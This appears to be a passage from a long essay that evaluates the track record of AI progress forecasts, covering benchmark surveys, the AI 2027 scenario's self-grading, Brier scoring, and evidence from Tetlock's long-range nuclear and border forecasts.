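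Forecasts for Cybench, a hacking test, were instead too low. Some respondents apparently did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because these might alarm regulators and the public, so their forecasts were partly about what companies would publish.

The final median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was accurate partly because later respondents had seen o3's score. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and it scored 24%, when the previous best was 2%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered in the weeks before the announcement.

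Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median probability was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI resolved all three questions as "yes". The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 that answering 50% each time would score. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

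Respondents who expected machines to surpass workers by 2030 forecast higher test scores than those who expected it later. The group with later dates was slightly more accurate, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. A year of test results therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's dates for advanced AI. Epoch AI explains that a person can expect rapid gains on tests and still expect a long wait for AI that replaces workers, if they think the tests leave out most of what workers do.

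### Forecasts for 2030 that AI has already passed

LEAP, the institute's standing panel, forecasts further ahead. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. In the first survey, in mid-2025, the median expert expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a central forecast of 90% or more. AI reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

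Forecasters expect the outcome to exceed their median half the time, so a single result above it doesn't show that the forecast was bad. The timing is more informative. The forecast was for the best score achieved by the end of 2030, which can't fall, and AI passed the median more than four years early.

Forecasts of programming ability went out of date even sooner. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 higher, at 53%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved, and one problem more or less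 changes the score by almost seven points. The reader also noted that four earlier models had solved three different problems between them, although none had solved more than one.

In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The evaluation group METR publishes this figure, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute found median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's median for the end of the year.

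Todd suggests one reason so many forecasts erred in the same direction. When scores are low, steady progress tends to multiply them, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who saw a test score go from 2% to 4% and expected another two points the next year would predict far too little progress. Todd admits making this mistake, and also assuming in early 2025 that a recent acceleration might fade. The second mistake would affect forecasts for every test at once, which is another reason not to count each beaten forecast as separate evidence.

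### A problem for 2054

The largest forecasting error was about mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this class was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

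Treated as a single date, the forecast missed by 28 years. We can get a rough probability for 2026 from the median by assuming that the typical researcher thought the chance was the same every year. A median 29 or 30 years away then implies a little over 2% a year, or about 4% by September 2026. That probability would get a Brier score of 0.92 and a logarithmic score of −3.2.

LEAP's experts came closer than AI Impacts' respondents on a similar question in August and September 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a 10% chance that AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50% in 2037 or 2038, about sixteen years before AI Impacts' date. Gold at the Olympiad between the two surveys may explain part of the difference, and LEAP's wording was also easier to satisfy. Even so,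 the 10% forecast for 2027 gets a Brier score of 0.81 if OpenAI's solution counts.

The experts' forecasts varied widely around that average. A quarter gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Many of the doubters relied on the historical record of one solution in 25 years. Others thought that these problems needed new concepts, which language models could not supply. Several argued that a 2027 prize was nearly impossible however good AI became, because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding one. Their low figures partly reflect the institute's procedures, so a grader can't treat them as pure doubt about AI.

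Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has a similar delay because it requires a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. It also requires the AI to work independently. Only 17 people had made a forecast when the median was December 2035. Todd notes that formal validation of OpenAI's solution could take several years, so the question may stay open long after September 2026.

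People close to the subject disagreed even more sharply. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of them. OpenAI produced the solution twenty months after Hassabis's statement and fifteen months after the Clay president's. A strict grader would mark Hassabis wrong on both the date and the company, but his forecast was still far more useful than the Clay president's as a guide to what was coming.

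Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting the result in July 2025. At the time, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". But picking out the few people who were right about one dramatic event, without checking their other forecasts, is an example of the forecaster's dilemma.

### Which forecasters came closest?

Todd's article of October 2026 compares several groups' forecasts over eighteen months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd suggests that someone who heard a leader promise something in six months, and assumed it would take six to eighteen, would have done "pretty well". Todd also ranks the scenario *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. However, *Grading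 AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as it described, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%.

Todd mostly compares each group's central forecast with the outcome and does not calculate a proper score, so a narrow miss looks the same whether the forecaster was confident or uncertain. Most of the tests measure closely related abilities over the same short period. Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and so has a stake in the result. But Todd also published personal errors, such as giving a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Of Todd's LEAP forecasts, three were within the stated range and two were much too slow.

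How accurate company leaders look depends on which of their claims a grader counts. Hassabis forecast eighteen months and it took twenty, while Dario Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code was months late at Anthropic itself. Both would fit Todd's rule reasonably well. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, made a much bolder claim. He posted on X in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". AI Forecast Ledger marks this forecast as missed. If "probably" meant 70%, its Brier score is 0.49.

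Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a more guarded forecast in his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, writing that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The Ledger marks this as missed too. That seems harsh, because he said only that it "may" happen, and programmers were handing whole tasks to AI agents by the end of 2025, although few companies could point to a large change in output.

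Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists went wrong in a different way. At a conference in Toronto, he said deep learning would outperform them within five years, then added that it might take ten. The Ledger cites Neiman Health Policy Institute figures showing that the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. A hospital that had followed his advice would have made the shortage of radiologists worse, however well AI could read scans by then.

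### Test scores and the economy

Hinton inferred an effect on jobs from a forecast about ability, and forecasters often make mistakes at that step. In an earlier Metaculus tournament, participants underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, meaning that its abilities grow faster than they are put to use. Driverless cars, for example, have to win approval city by city however well they drive.

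Revenue doesn't fit this pattern. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, while the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. Superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

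AI companies can beat every revenue forecast without visibly affecting the economy, since a hundred billion dollars is about a third of one percent of American output. Todd finds no large effects on GDP or employment so far, as most forecasters expected. Public concern has grown more slowly than AI Digest's respondents expected. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

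LEAP forecasters underestimated how much Americans would use generative AI at work, but they may have overestimated how fast that use would grow. Most expected workers to use it in 4% of work hours at the end of 2025, and Todd gives the outcome as 5.7%. The survey had told them that the share was 2% in late 2024, so they expected it to double. The researchers who made the 2024 estimate later revised it to about 4.1%. If the 5.7% is comparable with that figure, the share rose by about two fifths.

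AI has not yet had a large economic effect, but this gives little reason to trust people with late dates for AGI over people with early ones, because most of both groups expected no large effect by now. Todd, who thought AGI by 2030 quite possible, also wrote that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while". If one forecaster gave 95% to no large effect by now and another gave 90%, the Bayes factor between them is only 1.06. The lack of a large effect is strong evidence only against someone who confidently predicted upheaval by 2026.

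One LEAP forecast may discriminate better. The median expert expects the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with the 6.8% implied by the recent trend. A quarter of the experts expect a fall of 4% or more, and another quarter expect growth of at least 5%. But Murphy and colleagues did not ask how much of the change AI would cause, so a recession could make the most pessimistic experts appear right about AI even if it did not cause the job losses.

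## How is a whole scenario graded?

A scenario makes dozens of claims about products, revenue, governments and research, whereas a tournament question has one answer. A grader can mark each claim and count the correct ones, but the claims depend on one another.

Before he co-wrote *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario for the next five years of AI in a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like". Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called it almost entirely right but listed three errors. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He had also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't come. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. The 2021 post is also well known partly because it was accurate, and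 most people have forgotten the scenarios that did poorly.

A list of hits and misses would count all three errors the same way, even though the world moved faster than the story in two of them. For their second scenario, Kokotajlo and his co-authors measured how fast the world moved compared with the story.

### The pace of progress

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) states "predictive accuracy" as its goal and puts numbers on many of its claims. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 with a "pace of progress" multiplier. For a single metric, this is the predicted time to reach a given level divided by the actual time. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted.

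OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached it in October. Growth that was predicted to take two or three months therefore took six or seven, which gives a multiplier of about 0.3 to 0.5 on the predicted pace, depending on the exact dates. Lifland later put the figure at 44% in a reply to a critical article on the blog Second Thoughts.

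If the world hasn't reached the predicted level yet, the grader has to find the point in the scenario that matches the current level. The scenario predicted that AI would rise from 72% to 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score by then was 74.5%. Assuming the scenario's rise was a straight line, AI had covered 2.5 of the 13 points, or 19% of the predicted progress. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, exceeded the forecast of $18 billion, reaching about $20 billion.

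Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the metrics by category and concluded that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do. That is a sensible reason, and the figure they chose makes their forecast look less accurate than the alternatives would.

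In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) and used 75% to calculate new dates. Part of the increase may come from using a different list of predictions. They had dropped the mid-2025 test scores, some of which were far behind schedule, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which were mostly on schedule. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring current speed, but a track record should include them.

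The multiplier can also mislead when the starting point was wrong. The lowest grade in February was 17%, for *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower start, because the early-2025 estimate had been too high. Suppose uplift is forecast to rise from 1.2 to 1.4 but actually rises from 1.0 to 1.2. The increase matches the forecast, but uplift has only just reached the scenario's starting value, so the multiplier is zero. An error in the starting estimate therefore lowers the grade as if progress had been slow. The error still matters, because the scenario's later dates depended on that estimate.

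### From a pace to a date

The multiplier gives a new date for any event in the story:

new date = publication date + (story date − publication date) ÷ multiplier.

The scenario appeared about a quarter of the way through 2025. It has AI take over all coding at the start of 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. At 65% of the pace, the first event moves to 2025.25 + 1.75/0.65 = 2027.9, and the second to 2025.25 + 2.75/0.65 = 2029.5. These match Lifland and Kokotajlo's own range, "late-2027 to mid-2029". The other averages give earlier dates:

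| Multiplier | Where it comes from | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | The story itself | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 84% | Median of the 15 predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% | Mean of the 15, and the August 2026 estimate | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | Average by category | December 2027 | June 2029 |

The choice of average therefore moves superintelligence by almost a year, with the same evidence.

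The formula also assumes that the ratio stays constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to fall because computing power and research staff would grow more slowly, and their adjusted range was mid-2028 to mid-2030. A reader of Second Thoughts objected more fundamentally that *AI 2027* is really two stories, one in which AI improves steadily until early 2027 and another in which AI does the research itself and progress becomes explosive. All the graded predictions come from the first story, and we can't infer from the measured speed of steady progress whether the explosion will happen.

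### A good forecaster can score 56%

The multiplier is not a proper score, because it doesn't depend on how confident anyone was. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that events will move as fast as in the story gets the same 65% as someone who thinks there is a 90% chance.

A multiplier below 1 doesn't show that the authors were too optimistic, because a story made of the most likely steps usually finishes sooner than its author expects the real events to. Suppose a scenario has five steps in a row, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking eighteen. An author who gives each step its most likely length will write a scenario that takes two and a half years, but all five steps will go that fast only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). The median total is four and a half years, with two slow steps, and this is also the most likely total. An author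 whose beliefs are all correct will therefore most often get a multiplier of 2.5/4.5, or about 56%.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* in a similar way, one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. The story used the dates they thought most likely, not their medians, and Alexander described it at publication as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Taken literally, this means the authors saw an 80% chance of slower progress, so they expected the February result. It counts against readers who took the story's dates as medians, but hardly at all against the authors' stated beliefs.

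### Other people's grades

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work. An outside assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more favorable. It found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, about one month late. By the formula above, covering five months of the scenario in six months is a pace of about 83%.

Self-grading was more of a problem for the claims without numbers. In the story, AI could give terrorists substantial help in designing biological weapons. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that this seemed on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved to higher safety levels. A reader replied on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, that Anthropic had said only that it "could not rule out" needing its higher level. Raising a safety level as a precaution is weaker evidence than a demonstration that AI has the ability.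 Lifland and Kokotajlo were stricter about other claims. They called one passage about how companies train their models an easy prediction, since it was already true at publication, and admitted that the race between American companies was closer than in the story. In August they added that China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which it does by mid-2026 in the story.

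Naam (2026) gave the harshest grade, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam found that the tasks AI completes with 80% reliability in the story are 111 times as long as those OpenAI reports for real work inside the company, and 114 times as long as those Google reports.

Slow progress since publication can't explain all of a gap that large. If task length doubles every four months, a factor of 111 takes nearly seven doublings, or 27 months, but the scenario was less than 20 months old. At least some of the gap must have existed from the start, because real work is messier than METR's test tasks. But Naam found that the gap with OpenAI's figures had grown between June and October 2026, which a fixed difference between tests and real work wouldn't explain.

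Progress looked much better on METR's own tests. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that task length was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from their forecasting model that matched the scenario's dates. It was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had published with the scenario, because that graph contained an error and rose too steeply. A grader should use the published graph to score the forecast readers saw, and the corrected path to work out what the forecasting model implied.

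*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a physicist who writes as titotal, found other faults in the model and argued that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little theory or data behind it. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project conceded several mistakes and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic. One bug had made the median nine months too early. Together, the corrections moved one version's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered its probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. AI Futures Project rejected most of the other criticisms and replied that the alternative to a flawed model was intuition alone. That is a reasonable defence of building the model, but a reader in April 2025 could not have known that its median would move by more than two years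 once other people had checked it.

### Later, earlier, earlier still

The authors also kept changing their forecasts. Their dates moved later during 2025 and then came forward again. These are the medians for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it to write code:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
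| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's task lengths. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also cut the length of task that an automated coder must be able to do, from three years of human work to one. At a doubling time of four months, this second change brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the whole shift. He made it because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him, so this part of the revision was based on his judgment rather than a measurement.

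In August the authors reported that they had become somewhat more confident because three methods of forecasting the automated coder gave similar dates. They admitted in a footnote that they might have subconsciously chosen inputs that favored their existing views.

METR then published a report on Anthropic on 5 November. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, the speed-up due to AI is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7.

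Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that even their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 below 4%. Unlike the scenario, this forecast is a probability, so a grader can score it. If METR is right, the forecast's Brier score is at least 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible, and the model underestimated the speed-up.

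The authors all now forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also calculated that the speed-up multiplier was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story, having covered 24 months of the story's progress in 19 months, a pace of about 126%. In February, the closely related measure of uplift had scored 17%.

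The outcome depends on METR's number, which is an estimate. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier speed, and METR removed from its public report the evidence that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the change. If the true figure were 1.1, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of only 1.08 times, which should not have surprised anyone. Tadepalli (2026) at first largely confirmed METR's findings, but came to think that people were "updating too quickly". *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* argues that more computing power for experiments might explain much of the acceleration, and that automating AI research might not lead quickly to AI that beats experts in every field.

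### What the revisions do to the record

Good forecasters should revise their forecasts after new evidence, and the AI Futures Project publishes its reasons and keeps its old forecasts online. But the record now includes medians for similar milestones from 2027 to 2032, so whatever happens in those years, somebody will be able to quote a version that was nearly right. Scoring every version in full, as with any revised forecast, removes the advantage of picking the best one afterward.

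Readers can also check the size of the revisions before the outcome is known. If a forecaster reasons well and currently gives an event probability *p*, the squares of all later changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1, should add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.25 for a forecast of 55%. Corrections to the *AI 2027* model lowered its forecast from 55% to 30% before any news about AI came in. The square of that change is 0.0625, a quarter of the expected total. A forecaster whose squared changes regularly add up to more than the expected total is overreacting or correcting mistakes. One such sequence proves little, because the rule holds only on average.

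Before August 2026, the authors hadn't agreed on what they were forecasting. Some gave dates that took into account a possible government slowdown, and others assumed that development would go as fast as technology allowed. Since then, AI Futures Project has made only the second kind of forecast. If governments or companies do slow development in 2027, a grader could still score the earlier forecasts that allowed for a slowdown, but not the later ones, because they assume there isn't one.

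## Does accuracy on near questions carry over to distant ones?

Nobody can yet check today's forecasts for 2050, so people often judge them by how well the same forecasters did on questions that have already resolved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, partly because knowing which kinds of forecasters predict AI best would help people decide how much weight to give longer-range forecasts.

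A good short-range record is a reason to trust a forecaster on distant questions only if it reflects skill rather than luck, and if that skill lasts over longer horizons and extends to other kinds of question. Accurate forecasters must also disagree with inaccurate ones about the distant event, since otherwise it makes no difference whom a listener believes.

### Accuracy and long-run views in the XPT

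Participants in the XPT answered questions about the next few years and about risks up to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, compared their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions (out of 172) with their forecasts of various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The questions were therefore hard enough to separate participants from the public, but not experts from superforecasters.

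Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Weak evidence suggests that these medians beat the "no change" formula, but they did not beat the trend formula. The institute explains that the formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities, whose trends continued.

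### What the tournament could have detected

A study of 169 people has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21 at the usual 5% significance level. But scores on 38 questions are partly luck, which makes the measured correlation weaker than the true one. If luck accounted for half the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.30 would show up as 0.30 × √0.5, or 0.21. A true correlation of 0.2 would show up as 0.14, and the study would miss it more often than not. It would almost certainly detect a true correlation of 0.4.

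The XPT therefore gives good evidence against a strong link between accuracy and long-run views, but not against a weak one. A weak link would have little practical use anyway. With a correlation of 0.2, people whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average would differ from the average view by only a fifth of a standard deviation.

A correlation can also be zero when accuracy does matter. Suppose less accurate people overestimate a risk as often as they underestimate it. The average view is then the same at every level of accuracy, but more accurate people agree more closely. To detect this, a researcher would have to compare the spread of answers at each level of accuracy.

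Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, so a score based on those alone would depend far more on luck. The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and will show whether the people who did well over three years also did well over eight.

### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would declare itself a nuclear power, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede.

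Fifteen of the participants counted as specialists in nuclear weapons, and nine as specialists in border disputes. These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Other participants | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Borders** | | | |
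| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other participants | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Always "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Nuclear specialists were more accurate than the other participants at every horizon, while border specialists had no advantage at any. Everyone's accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, but it fell much faster on border questions. The nuclear specialists also beat a formula that was given the actual number of countries that would change status. At 25 years, they scored 0.05 and the formula scored 0.10 (lower is better).

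Two forecasting methods can score equally well on near questions and very differently on distant ones. The "no change" formula did as well as the nuclear specialists at five years, because almost nothing had happened yet, but its score was more than twice as bad as theirs at 25 years. The XPT's participants also failed to beat "no change" over about three years, but that doesn't show they would fail to beat it over 25.

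*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply by the same researchers to commentators, reports how well people distinguished countries that would acquire nuclear weapons from those that wouldn't. Its score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Nuclear specialists' scores fell only from 0.98 on five-year forecasts to 0.97 on 25-year forecasts, while other participants' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On questions about borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

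These results rest on very few events. India, Pakistan and North Korea account for every "yes" on the nuclear questions, and Pakistan alone counts five times because its 1998 tests fell within several of the deadlines set in 1988 and 1997. The significance test treats 126 combinations of country and deadline as independent, which exaggerates how sure we can be of the specialists' advantage. Participants also spent only about a minute on each country, answered in steps of ten percentage points, and chose "zero" 65% of the time.

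Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters "a sporting chance". They present the result as showing that long-range skill can exist, and accept that sceptics can fairly complain about the choice of questions.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested why specialist knowledge helped more in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons than in forecasting border changes. He argued that such knowledge helps most when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs particular materials, skills and motives, and specialists can check for them. Borders change for too many different reasons for specialists to do the same.

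AI progress has some of the same regularity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, noted that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been "impressively regular". It reported similar trends in AI performance, which are a reason to hope that skill at forecasting test scores lasts for some years. But because no one has built transformative AI, there is no checklist for it like the one for nuclear weapons, and experts disagree about which steps remain.

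### Nuclear war by 2097

In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The first two deadlines have passed without such a use, and the last is in 2097. If the chance is the same in every decade, the chance over *n* decades is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *f* is the chance for one decade. This gives a rough check on whether the answers fit together:

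| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Constant risk of 5% a decade | 5% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
| Other participants | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Constant risk of 13% a decade | 13% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The specialists' answers are close to what a constant risk implies. The other participants' answers rise much too slowly to fit a constant risk, but part of the mismatch may come from averaging people with very different views, and some of these participants may have expected the risk to fall.

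The specialists were more accurate than everyone else on the two deadlines that have passed, with an average Brier score of 0.01 against 0.06, and their answers were more consistent. Both are reasons to trust them more about 2097. However, their average for 2097 was 40% and everyone else's was 42%, so favoring the specialists would barely change a listener's estimate, even if accuracy on near questions carried over perfectly to distant ones.

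The specialists' lead also depends on no one having used a nuclear weapon by 2007. If someone had, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, reversing the ranking. Tetlock and colleagues warn that sudden disasters will always hurt the reputation of top forecasters who dismissed the risk more firmly than other people. A sudden advance has the same effect, as it did for the superforecasters, who had put the chance of the Olympiad gold medal at 2.3%.

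To estimate accuracy beyond 25 years, the researchers fitted a curve to the scores at the three horizons and extended it. On this projection, nuclear specialists would still beat a constant forecast of 50% after a century, while forecasts about borders would stop doing so soon after 50 years. This is a low standard, since a forecast of "no change" also beat 50% at 25 years on both subjects. A curve fitted to one quarter-century also can't allow for a change in how quickly events happen, which many people expect advanced AI to bring.

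### Old technology forecasts

In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser explains why he learned little from the studies he found that had graded large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The forecasts rarely came with probabilities, and there was usually no simple forecasting method to compare them with. Many were also too vague to grade. One, made in 1964, was that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which could describe a chess computer or something far more capable.

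Open Philanthropy then commissioned a new study, which Mullins completed in 2018, with a target of at least 400 gradable forecasts. Muehlhauser chose source documents from after about 1965 whose authors seemed to have made a serious effort, and Mullins published the forecasts and the evidence used to grade them. The study compared the forecasts' success rate with that of random guesses about timing.

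Mullins's grading method made the study's success rate hard to interpret. Mullins treated each forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a given year. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, but it counted as 13 years wrong because the stations already had them in 1972. A forecast that fusion power would *not* be a significant source of energy in 2000 has no arrival date, and Mullins gave many forecasts of this kind a timing error of zero. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study, though he thought others could regrade its forecasts with a better method.

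Kurzweil's 1999 book made predictions for 2009 and 2019, which allows a rough comparison of one technology forecaster's accuracy at ten and twenty years. Armstrong's volunteers gave the 2019 predictions lower marks, so Kurzweil's accuracy seems to have fallen as the horizon doubled. However, the predictions for the two years were different, and those for 2019 may have been bolder.

Muehlhauser also corrected the common belief that Tetlock's original research showed experts doing no better than chance beyond five years. By the measure Tetlock used, experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead, and about 13% at longer horizons, mostly three to five years. In a later tournament, ordinary forecasters were about as good as chance a year before a question closed, but superforecasters were roughly as accurate a year before as four months before.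 Skill at forecasting months ahead can therefore carry over to forecasts a year ahead, and in some subjects to forecasts decades ahead. No good study has yet tested whether it carries over to forecasts of new technology decades ahead.

### A million resolved questions

The largest study of forecasting accuracy, published in *PNAS* in 2026, covers about a million resolved questions from the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold and the forecasting site Metaculus. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. According to the study's abstract, quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026), events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time. The questions spanned twelve subject areas and horizons "ranging from hours to years".

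The researchers also found that forecasts were systematically too high for technology, military conflicts and international relations, and too low for elections, according to *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב* (בליזובסקי, 2026), a Hebrew news report on the study. The technology result doesn't necessarily contradict the record on AI tests, where forecasts were mostly too low, because "technology" covers many things besides AI ability. For example, a question about whether a company will release a product by June can resolve "no" because of a delay unrelated to the product's quality.

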